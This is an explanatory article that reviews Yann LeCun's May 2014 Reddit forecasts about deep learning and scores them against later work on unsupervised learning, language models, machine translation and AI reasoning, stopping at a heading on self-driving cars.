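# Yann LeCun's May 2014 Reddit forecasts about deep learning and how they turned out

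## The May 2014 question session and what LeCun forecast

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist who helped found deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its many internal connections. On 15 May 2014, a few months after becoming director of Facebook's new AI laboratory, LeCun answered questions from the public on Reddit. Among other things, he said what deep learning would need next, which applications would matter most in the coming decade (to May 2024), which companies were overselling AI, and how he expected advanced AI to arrive. LeCun has since shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and left Facebook, now Meta, to become executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, as Tom Mitchell notes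 in the podcast *Machine Learning*.

### LeCun and Facebook's laboratory

LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent about a year in Toronto with the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and joined Bell Labs in New Jersey in 1988. There he developed the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters across an image. A filter that detects a vertical stroke can detect it anywhere on the page, so the network does not have to relearn each character for every position. Banks used the technology to read cheques. According to Piatetsky's *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*, one system was reading 10 to 20% of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s.

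Neural networks then fell out of fashion, and LeCun worked on image compression for about five years. He became a professor at New York University in 2003. Around that time he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal began what he jokingly called a "conspiracy" to interest other researchers in learning representations, the internal features a network computes from its input.

Facebook first approached LeCun in 2013 for advice. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, which he had founded, he recalled telling the company that he would not leave the university or New York, and suggesting other people it could approach. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, approached him again in late November. LeCun told Mitchell that he then set three conditions: the laboratory would publish its research, he would stay in New York, and he would keep a part-time position at the university.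 Zuckerberg agreed. LeCun announced the appointment on 9 December 2013 in a post reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013). He ended the post by saying that the laboratory was hiring. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (AFP, 2013) reported that the laboratory would have sites in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, and that he would start in January.

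By May, he had been in the job for about four months. He knew the field as well as anyone, but he was also recruiting for a company laboratory and had invented the method that was winning, so he had a stake in some of the questions people asked him.

### The session and its record

In an "ask me anything" session, or AMA, a guest opens a public discussion thread, anyone with an account can post a question, and the guest chooses which ones to answer in writing. LeCun held his on r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum for people who study or practise machine learning. The format affects how his forecasts can be scored, because the replies are brief and informal and the person asking often set the time horizon.

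The wording of LeCun's answers comes from excerpts that readers published at the time, not from the full thread. The largest selection, *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* on the machine learning blog FastML, groups hand-picked answers by topic. Deniz Yuret chose a shorter set for students in the blog post *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* (2014), dated 18 May. A comment posted on another discussion forum within days of the session quotes two answers about the hopes, fears and dangers attached to AI. The session took place on Thursday 15 May, according to *Reddit, Meetups* (2014), an entry on the blog Nuit Blanche published the next day.

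The wording matches where FastML and Yuret excerpt the same answers, so both were probably copying rather than paraphrasing. FastML often leaves out the question, however, which makes it hard to tell how narrowly LeCun meant a reply. The excerpts are also only a selection, so a topic's absence from them is not evidence that he didn't discuss it.

Two interviews that LeCun gave around the same time cover similar topics and are easy to confuse with the Reddit session. In February 2014 he said that people would eventually build machines to rival human intelligence, but he gave no date (Piatetsky, 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*). He told the NYU Center for Data Science that such machines were "far away".

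### Deep learning in the spring of 2014

Most of what deep learning could do at the time came from supervised learning, in which a network is trained on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Suppose someone collects 10,000 photographs and labels each one "cat" or "dog". The network predicts the label for a photograph, and the training program compares the prediction with the correct label. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how much each connection in the network contributed to the error, and the program adjusts the connections slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the network can tell cats from dogs in new photographs.

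Unsupervised learning is training on data without human labels, so the system must find structure in the data itself. An autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to reproduce its input through a restricted internal representation. Given the same photographs without the marks, it might have to compress each one into a few hundred numbers and rebuild the picture from them. It can only do this well if those numbers capture regularities in the pictures, such as edges, textures and common shapes. Researchers can use this as pretraining, a long first phase of training, usually without labels, before they adapt a model to a particular task. Another kind of unsupervised learning hides part of the data, such as one word in a sentence, and trains the system to predict it from the rest. LeCun later preferred to call this self-supervised learning.

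Supervised learning had changed the field's standing through ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on a very large labelled collection. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so the organisers let each program name five categories and counted an error only when none of them matched the label. The best entry in 2011 had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 Hinton and two colleagues at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable parameters and reduced the error rate to 16.4%. The runner-up that year used older techniques and had an error rate of 26.2%.

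*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' paper, calls that result a turning point. In the 2013 contest, most of the 24 teams used deep convolutional networks, and the winning error fell to 11.7%. A team that included LeCun won the separate task of locating an object within the picture. LeCun later told Mitchell that in 2012 the main computer vision conference would not accept a paper that used neural networks, and that by 2014 it would not accept one that didn't. His claim on Reddit was milder: getting neural network papers accepted had been very difficult until the year before.

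In February 2014 LeCun told Piatetsky that the networks then in practical use were not very different from those of the late 1980s. The scale had changed, however. Researchers now trained and ran networks with as many as 12 layers, and sometimes billions of connections, on graphics processors. These chips were built for drawing images and carry out many simple calculations at once. Researchers also had millions of training examples and a few new tricks, including dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units during training so that the network does not depend on particular combinations of them.

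Deep networks had also outperformed older methods in speech recognition. On one standard test of telephone conversations, researchers cut the share of wrongly transcribed words from 27.4% to 18.5% by replacing the older statistical model of speech sounds with a deep network. Unsupervised pretraining had led to the first advances, but Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, reported that it was unnecessary where labelled data were plentiful. A few weeks before the Reddit session, Schmidhuber (2014) opened his survey of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, with the numerous contests that deep networks had won.

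Deep learning had made less progress with written language than with images and speech. Most language systems still relied on linear models, which add up weighted features, such as the presence of a certain word. There could be a huge number of features, nearly all of them absent from any given sentence. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) had trained neural networks to find their own features instead, and its authors expected colleagues to ask why they should abandon hard-won expertise in designing features by hand. Even in late 2015, *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* described the switch to neural networks as recent and reported "some success". Anyone who forecast in May 2014 that deep learning would take over language processing was therefore extrapolating from images and speech.

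### The forecasts

The forecasts below are in LeCun's own words where those are short enough to quote. The last four come from the two answers in the forum comment, and the rest come from FastML.

| What he forecast | His words | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised learning is where the field is going | "everyone agrees that the future is in unsupervised learning" | None |
| Video and language will require it | "believed to be essential for video and language" | None |
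| Getting it to work will be a main challenge | "making unsupervised learning actually work" | "the next several years" |
| So will joining deep learning with reasoning | "Integrating deep learning (or representation learning) with reasoning" | "the next several years"; also named for the next 5 to 10 years |
| Learning from sequences is a problem to be solved | "Learning with temporal/sequential signals: language, video, speech" | 5 to 10 years: May 2019 to May 2024 |
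| Deep learning will move into new areas | "language understanding, video, and control/planning" | None ("the next frontier") |
| Language processing will come to rely on learning from end to end | "It's bound to happen for NLP" | None |
| Language and dialogue will be among the biggest applications | "Natural language understanding and natural dialog systems" | "the coming decade": May 2024 |
| So will self-driving cars | "Self-driving cars" | "the coming decade": May 2024 |
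| So will robots | "Robots (maintenance robots and such)" | "the coming decade": May 2024 |
| Some much-publicised AI companies are overselling | "mostly hype" (of the start-up Vicarious) | None |
| AI will make roads safer and assist doctors | "reduce traffic accidents, help our doctors make medical decisions" | None |
| Advanced AI will arrive gradually | "It will be progressive, and it will give us time to think" | None |
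| AI will be about as disruptive as earlier inventions | "not be any more or any less disruptive" (than plumbing, cars or the internet) | None |
| Dangerous machines are a long way off | "still very, very far" (from an existential risk) | None |

Of the three time horizons, only "the next several years" is LeCun's own phrase. He gave no end date, though a reader in 2014 would probably have taken it to mean less than a decade. One questioner asked which problems needed solving within 5 to 10 years, and another asked what machine learning's biggest applications would be in the coming decade. LeCun accepted both time frames by answering, but did not repeat them.

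LeCun's forecasts leave some room for interpretation. When he called something a big challenge for the next several years, he was predicting where researchers would have to put their effort, and he could be right about that even if the effort failed. A stricter reader might take him to have meant that researchers would succeed. His answer on applications is firmer, since a technology can hardly be one of the biggest applications of its decade while it is still a prototype. But he gave no number of users, cars or robots, so anyone judging that answer has to decide how much use is enough.

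Much of the session was about LeCun's research preferences rather than his forecasts. He said that he hated sampling, which means drawing random examples from a model's probability distribution, and that he preferred autoencoders to the Boltzmann machines Hinton favoured because autoencoders coped better with large problems. He listed four uses for unsupervised learning (learning features, exploring data, compression, and generating new data) and said that only the first interested him. These preferences help explain what he expected, but they cannot be checked against later events as his predictions can.

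He also advised students to take as many mathematics and physics courses as they could, and suggested that anyone impressed by a claim to have solved general intelligence ask for the system's error rate on ImageNet or on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He told practitioners to keep enlarging a network until its accuracy stopped improving, constrain it so that it did not memorise its training data, then enlarge it again and pretrain it without labels. When a newcomer asked for promising research areas, he named about ten, including long-term dependencies in data and the combination of representation learning with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The list overlaps with his forecasts, but he did not say that any of these ideas would work by a given year.

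Each forecast can receive one of four verdicts. It is borne out if what LeCun described had happened by the date attached to it, and partly borne out if only some of it had happened or if it happened late. It is not borne out if the date passed with little progress or if events went the other way. It is impossible to score if it has no date or test that could settle the matter. An undated forecast that something is "bound to happen" can still be judged borne out once the thing has happened, but it cannot be judged wrong before then. A favourable verdict does not measure foresight, because some of these expectations were already common in LeCun's circle, as he indicated when he said that "everyone" there shared his view of unsupervised learning.

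## Unsupervised learning as the future of the field

When LeCun said that "the future is in unsupervised learning", supervised learning was getting better results almost everywhere, as he acknowledged. In the answers collected by FastML, he said of unsupervised learning that "few of us believe that we have found a good solution". His evidence supported a narrower claim, that pretraining without labels still helped when labelled examples were scarce or each label carried little information. His example was his own laboratory's work on finding pedestrians in photographs.

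### The pedestrian experiment

In *Pedestrian Detection with Unsupervised Multi-Stage Feature Learning* (2012), which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2013, Sermanet, Kavukcuoglu, LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on INRIA, a collection of street photographs. They cut out a 126-by-78-pixel window around each pedestrian, added mirrored, shifted and rescaled copies, and mixed in an equal number of windows showing only background. This gave them 21,845 training examples, while the ImageNet contest supplied more than a million. The labels were also weak, since each recorded only whether the window contained a pedestrian.

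The team tested two changes to the network. One was to pretrain its filters without labels. The other, which they called multi-stage features, was to give the final classifier the output of both layers, so that it could use fine detail as well as overall shape. The table gives the share of pedestrians each version missed at an average of one false alarm per image.

| Features given to the classifier | Labels only | Pretraining, then labels |
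|---|---|---|
| Second layer only | 23.39% | 17.1% |
| Both layers | 17.29% | 10.55% |

Pretraining removed about 27% of the errors in the simpler network and 39% in the one with multi-stage features, so it reduced errors beyond what the better design achieved alone. The four-way comparison covered only the INRIA dataset. On other datasets, the full system did well with large, clear pedestrians but worse than most of its rivals on one set of lower-resolution street scenes.

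The researchers also pretrained the network on the same windows that they later used with labels, so they were getting more out of a small dataset. The experiment did not test pretraining with thousands of times more unlabelled data than labelled data, which is how unsupervised learning later succeeded.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns

The pretraining method was a convolutional version of the sparse autoencoder, which LeCun's laboratory favoured. It describes each image as a weighted sum of small patterns, such as edges and corners. If *x* is the image, *D* the dictionary of patterns and *z* the list of weights, training looks for the *D* and *z* that minimise

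‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The expression ‖*x* − *Dz*‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original image and the rebuilt one at every pixel. The sparsity penalty, λ‖*z*‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. If λ is 0.5, a description with a reconstruction error of 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to 6 has a total of 1 + 3 = 4. A rougher description with an error of 2 and absolute values that add up to 2 has a total of 2 + 1 = 3. Training minimizes this total, so it favors the rougher description.

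The penalty is needed because the dictionary holds more patterns than the image has pixels. Without the penalty, the system could rebuild any picture perfectly, including random noise, and learn nothing about what real pictures have in common. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation for the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the same danger with autoencoders, since one that reconstructs every input without error has merely learned to copy.

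Searching for the best weights is slow, so Sermanet and colleagues also trained an encoder, a single convolutional layer, to predict them directly from the image. They alternated between finding the best weights for an image and slightly adjusting the dictionary and encoder. Once the first layer was trained, they used its output to train the second layer in the same way. They used labels only in the final step, when they attached a classifier and trained the whole network.

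This helps explain LeCun's advice to enlarge a network and then pretrain it. A large network can easily memorise a small labelled dataset, but pretraining trains its extra connections on the images themselves.

The advice did not last for supervised networks. LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton, Bengio and others had been "obsessed" with unsupervised learning because they thought each layer had to learn something useful before backpropagation could train the whole network. They were wrong, because a simpler rule for when a unit responds, proper scaling of the signals between layers and a few other tricks let researchers train every layer at once using labels alone. LeCun called this a surprise. He was giving up on layer-by-layer pretraining as a way to prepare supervised networks, not on his forecast that systems would one day do most of their learning without labels.

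### Predicting the next word

The method that did succeed is simpler than a sparse autoencoder. A program splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the text up to some point and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then looks up the probability given to the token that really came next and calculates the loss:

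loss = −log *p*(next word | earlier words)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 2 bits if the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.25, 1 bit at 0.5, and zero at 1. Backpropagation reduces the loss, as in supervised learning, but nobody has to label the data because the text contains the answers. To predict the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", a network has to keep track of "keys" being plural, and learning facts helps it predict words in other sentences.

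Researchers had parts of this method before 2014. LeCun told Mitchell that *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* trained a network to score real snippets of text higher than copies with the central word replaced. Google's Word2vec, from 2013, learned a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. Surprisingly, subtracting the numbers for France from those for Paris and adding those for the United Kingdom gave a result close to the numbers for London.

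Larger versions followed. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in hidden words in a passage. It used a transformer, a network design in which each word's representation draws directly on the other words around it. OpenAI's GPT models used transformers to predict the next word, an approach that LeCun told Mitchell proved easier to scale up than BERT. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. It could attempt many new tasks after reading a few examples, without further training.

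LeCun told Manyika that he had advocated self-supervised learning for years but "did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP" (natural language processing), a field that had not particularly interested him. He was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

### How much pretraining contributes

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text before any further training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is a strong endorsement of LeCun's forecast from a company whose approach LeCun criticises.

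The record covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on parts of its own code that it had kept out of training. It measures their average next-token loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation using natural logarithms, which give a loss of 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, where base-2 logarithms give 2. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

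Most of the recent improvement came over a short period. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The cause is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI may simply have been catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had only a small amount of test data, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

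The slow period before 2026 is more relevant to LeCun's forecast. Pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet the models became far more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, both from that period, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss cannot measure that kind of progress because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

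In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates the split for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those trained to reason, newer models were better than older ones with the same pretraining loss, and this improvement was about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models (plausible range 35 to 75%). If this is right, about half of the recent progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models.

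From 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in his talks, with self-supervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He gave reinforcement learning such a small part because a reward is just one number, so a system needs an enormous number of trials to learn from it. Companies now train language models in the order he described, but reinforcement learning has turned out to play a much larger part than he suggested. This is partly because a pretrained model already gets some answers right, and a computer can often check a program or a proof automatically.

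### Why video was harder

LeCun had expected the breakthrough to come from video. He told Manyika that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before language models took off. He hoped that a system trained to predict what happens next would discover for itself that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. In September 2016 he still argued that a machine should be able to predict any part of its input, such as the next frames of a video (The Register, 2016).

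Part of the difficulty is expressing uncertainty. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words can give each word a probability. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is small for video, has 4,096 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels each. That allows 256^4096 different images, a number with almost 10,000 digits, so no program can list a probability for every one. A network could instead predict a single image, but then it tends to produce a blur. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the image with the smallest expected squared error shows a faint ball in both places.

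A page of text also has an astronomical number of possible versions, and language models handle this by predicting one word at a time, so the count alone does not settle the matter. Researchers have tried the same thing with video, cutting it into small squares and treating each square like a word. LeCun told Manyika that this "doesn't work that well" because so much of the detail is unpredictable. He gave Mitchell the example of a country road with trees and a pond. A driver needs to know what the other cars will do, but a model that predicts every pixel must also predict how each leaf and ripple will move.

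One way round the problem was adversarial training, in which one network makes up images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In July 2016 LeCun called it the most important recent breakthrough in deep learning, according to KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016), though two years earlier he had said that generating data did not interest him. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a corrupted image a little at a time, now generate convincing pictures and video clips. They count against his remark to Mitchell that generative prediction does not really work for anything except language. His objection is stronger when the aim is to understand a scene or plan an action, because realistic detail, such as the look of a leaf, is of little use for those tasks.

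### JEPA and world models

LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the representation of missing data instead of the data itself. An encoder *E* turns the visible part of a video, *x*, into a list of numbers. It does the same for the part to be predicted, *y*. A second network, the predictor *P*, then tries to get from one to the other, and training reduces the difference:

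‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The encoder can leave out the leaves and ripples because the system doesn't have to redraw them. But it can also turn every video into the same list of zeros. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, although the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty in training a JEPA.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, prevents collapse by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of unlabeled internet video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its output. The classifier correctly identified 77.3% of actions in a standard set of short clips of people handling objects. On kitchen videos, the system's top five predictions included the person's next action 39.7% of the time, averaged across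 types of action.

The researchers then used less than 62 hours of video from robot arms to turn V-JEPA 2 into a world model, which predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and an action. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicted the outcomes of different sequences of movements and chose the sequence that came closest. In two laboratories that had supplied no training data, it picked up and placed objects in 65 to 80% of attempts. That is promising for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and simple.

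Unsupervised learning has progressed further with still images. DINOv3, a 7-billion-parameter network that Meta released in August 2025, learned from 1.7 billion images without labels. Like a JEPA, it compares representations of altered versions of an image rather than reconstructing pixels. A simple classifier using its features correctly identified 88.4% of ImageNet pictures with a single guess. LeCun told Mitchell that such features now outperform any supervised system. That fairly describes DINOv3's results on tasks such as outlining objects, but on ImageNet the best models trained on captioned images were still about a percentage point ahead.

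LeWorldModel, a later system based on the design, learns a world model from raw pixels on robotics tasks and adds a term to its loss to prevent collapse, according to the newsletter *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation*.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, takes its name from his term for the kind of intelligence found in animals and people. He told Mitchell that he wants to explain how a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill a dishwasher the first time someone asks. He plans to train world models on video and other sensor data and stack them in levels. The lower levels would predict the next moment in detail, and the higher ones would predict further ahead in broad outline. A robot could then plan a long task in large steps and work out the small movements as it went. He has described this as his research programme for the rest of his career and has given no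 date for it.

### How far LeCun was right

LeCun's forecast that the future lay in unsupervised learning has proved correct. The most capable AI systems of 2026 begin with a long phase of training on unlabelled data, and their later training builds on what they learned in that phase.

LeCun's other answers on Reddit make it hard to argue that next-word prediction is really supervised learning, with labels taken from the text itself, and that his side won by renaming it. Among the promising areas for newcomers, he listed unsupervised learning by "prediction-based methods for temporal/sequential signals", which describes next-word prediction well. He also said that future AI systems would use temporal prediction, and he praised the work on neural language models by Bengio, Tomas Mikolov of Word2vec and others.

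He deserves less credit for the details. He expected unsupervised learning to advance through video, and he wanted it for the features it produced, whereas a GPT model is designed to generate text. He also did not anticipate how much pretrained models would gain from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, and from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

He was also right to expect that making unsupervised learning work would be a main challenge for "the next several years." BERT appeared four years later, and researchers are still working on video. His claim that video and language would both require unsupervised learning holds for language, but the strong results from captioned images leave open whether a system could learn to understand video from human-written descriptions instead.

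## Language, reasoning and the applications expected within ten years

LeCun was surprised that unsupervised learning succeeded first with text, but he had expected deep learning to take over language processing. In the answers that FastML collected, he named machine translation as one promising application. He argued that as researchers gather more data, their methods rely more on learning, until a system learns the whole task end to end. He said this had already happened with speech, handwriting and object recognition.

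### From translation pipelines to ChatGPT

In May 2014 the standard translation program was a pipeline of separate parts. One part matched the words in millions of sentences with the words in their translations. Another used those matches to build a table pairing phrases with their translations, such as "pomme de terre" with "potato". Other parts estimated how far each phrase should move in the new sentence and how fluent the result would sound. Engineers decided what each part measured and how much weight it carried. If the first part matched two words wrongly, the mistake went into the phrase table, and the later parts could not trace it to its source.

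End-to-end learning replaces all this with one network that takes in a French sentence and produces an English one. Training adjusts the whole network at once to bring its output closer to human translations. Nobody has to define a phrase or write a rule for word order, but engineers can no longer repair one part separately.

The first strong results came four months after the Reddit session. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained networks at Google that compressed an English sentence into 8,000 numbers and then wrote a French sentence from them. BLEU, a standard measure of translation, scores from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. Five of these networks working together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best system on that test, which also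 used phrases.

Compressing a long sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers loses detail. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) let the network look back at the original sentence and weight its words differently for each word of the translation. This technique, called attention, raised their score on the same test from 17.8 to 26.8. Much of the remaining gap came from rare words missing from the network's vocabulary. On sentences without such words, a version they trained for longer scored 36.2, slightly ahead of the phrase-based system's 35.6.

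By 2016 a combination of Google's networks had reached 41.2. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) also reported that human raters found about 60% fewer errors than in the phrase-based system Google was then using, although the test used simple, isolated sentences. Google began putting the new system into its public translation service that autumn. In translation, what LeCun had called "bound to happen" took about two and a half years.

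LeCun's interest in language seems to have faded soon afterwards. In 2018 he debated Christopher Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, about how much linguistic structure engineers should build into their systems. Near the end he called language "sort of an epiphenomenon" of human intelligence and "number 300 in the list of 500 problems". Jon Gauthier's blog post *LeCun: Language is the next frontier for AI—or not* (2018) contrasted this with the Reddit answers and with a 2015 article that again quoted LeCun calling language the next frontier. Gauthier, whom Manning had advised, allowed that someone could legitimately change their mind in four years, and hoped that language researchers were starting to dismiss the hype about deep learning.

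The two statements can both be true. Deep learning could master language next, and that could still reveal little about how an animal finds its way around a room. But LeCun was also saying what researchers should work on first, and his 2014 answer was the better guide to that. BERT and the first GPT model both appeared within a year of the debate. His remark in the debate that language is "not that complicated" has held up better than the ranking, since training models to predict the next word turned out to work very well.

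LeCun also forecast "natural dialog systems" within the decade. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a pretrained model trained further on example conversations and human feedback. A year later the company reported 100 million weekly users. On 13 May 2024, two days before LeCun's ten years were up, it announced GPT-4o, which could reply to speech in about a third of a second on average. The forecast therefore came true on time, although it would have looked doubtful for most of the decade.

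Whether these systems understand language is more contentious. At a conference in July 2026, LeCun acknowledged that large language models can pass the bar exam and write code, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He complained to Manyika that they can fail on unusual questions. Companies pay experts to write answers for further training, but there are endless possible questions, and a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly fail at something basic. Such failures are a reason to check a model's answers, but they don't disprove a forecast about which applications would be big.

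### How models came to reason

LeCun expected that combining deep learning with reasoning would be a big challenge for "the next several years". He regards search as the core of reasoning, with one component proposing solutions and another checking them. As he told Manyika, the idea goes back to the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. Its weakness was that the number of possibilities grows extremely fast. A salesman who has to visit 20 cities and return home can choose among about 60 million billion routes.

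Learning helps by guiding the search. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used one network to identify promising moves and another to evaluate positions, so the program didn't have to search most of the possibilities. The match took place less than two years after LeCun's answer, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

Researchers made progress on less tidy problems by having language models write out their reasoning steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that a large Google model solved 18% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered directly, and 57% after seeing a few worked examples. Each new word can depend on the intermediate results already written, so the model can spread a hard calculation over many small predictions.

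In January 2024 DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combined learning and formal reasoning more directly. A conventional program deduced everything it could from a geometry problem, and when that wasn't enough to solve it, a language model generated a point or line to add to the diagram. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. By May 2024 researchers had combined learning with reasoning in several narrow areas, but general-purpose models still reasoned unreliably.

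That changed within months, largely through reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. Suppose a model attempts an equation 16 times and gets it right 4 times. A program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each reward:

advantage = reward − average reward

The correct attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the words in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the equation. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, become more common.

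OpenAI's first model of this kind, o1, appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) compared it with GPT-4o on a difficult American high school mathematics contest. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring system to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

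LeCun is describing this last method when he tells Manyika that models which produce many sequences of words and rate them use a "very primitive" form of search. He says a pure language model does not search at all, since it just writes one word after another. He thinks the search should take place in an abstract, continuous representation, as he believes it does in people.

Simple arithmetic shows why he might expect searching over words to fail on long problems. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time, its chance of a faultless proof is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A system that could only judge finished proofs would therefore need tens of thousands of attempts. But if a checker can examine each step as the model writes it, the model only has to redo the steps that fail, and needs about 111 single-step attempts in total. Real proofs are harder, because a valid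 step may not help complete the proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate's error grows only slightly faster than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years.

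On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) confirmed the proof, an extension to a wider family of functions, and a 76,000-line version that followed on 25 November.

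The proof is strong evidence that language models can reason their way to something new. Searching over words may be primitive, but it was enough to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. LeCun's preferred alternative, planning in an abstract representation, has so far been used to move robot arms over short distances.

LeCun's objection holds up better as a point about efficiency. The first version of the proof was more than 200 times as long as the second, which suggests that Claude reached it indirectly, though people also tend to shorten their proofs after finding them. A language model that outputs words does not necessarily do all its reasoning in words. Between one word and the next, it performs many calculations on continuous representations, and some of the abstraction LeCun wants may already be happening in those calculations.

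Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well. LeCun told Manyika that a system can rate its own output when that output is a program or a proof. No equivalent of the proof checker Lean can decide whether a business plan is sound or whether a robot is about to drop a plate. Alpöge also contributed, guiding the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). LeCun had told Manyika that for a long time scientists would direct AI much as an adviser directs a doctoral student. Alpöge's account fits that description better at the start of the work than at the end.

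LeCun correctly predicted that researchers would have to put their effort into reasoning. If he also meant that they would succeed within several years, he was partly right, because general-purpose models began to reason well only about a decade later.

### Self-driving cars

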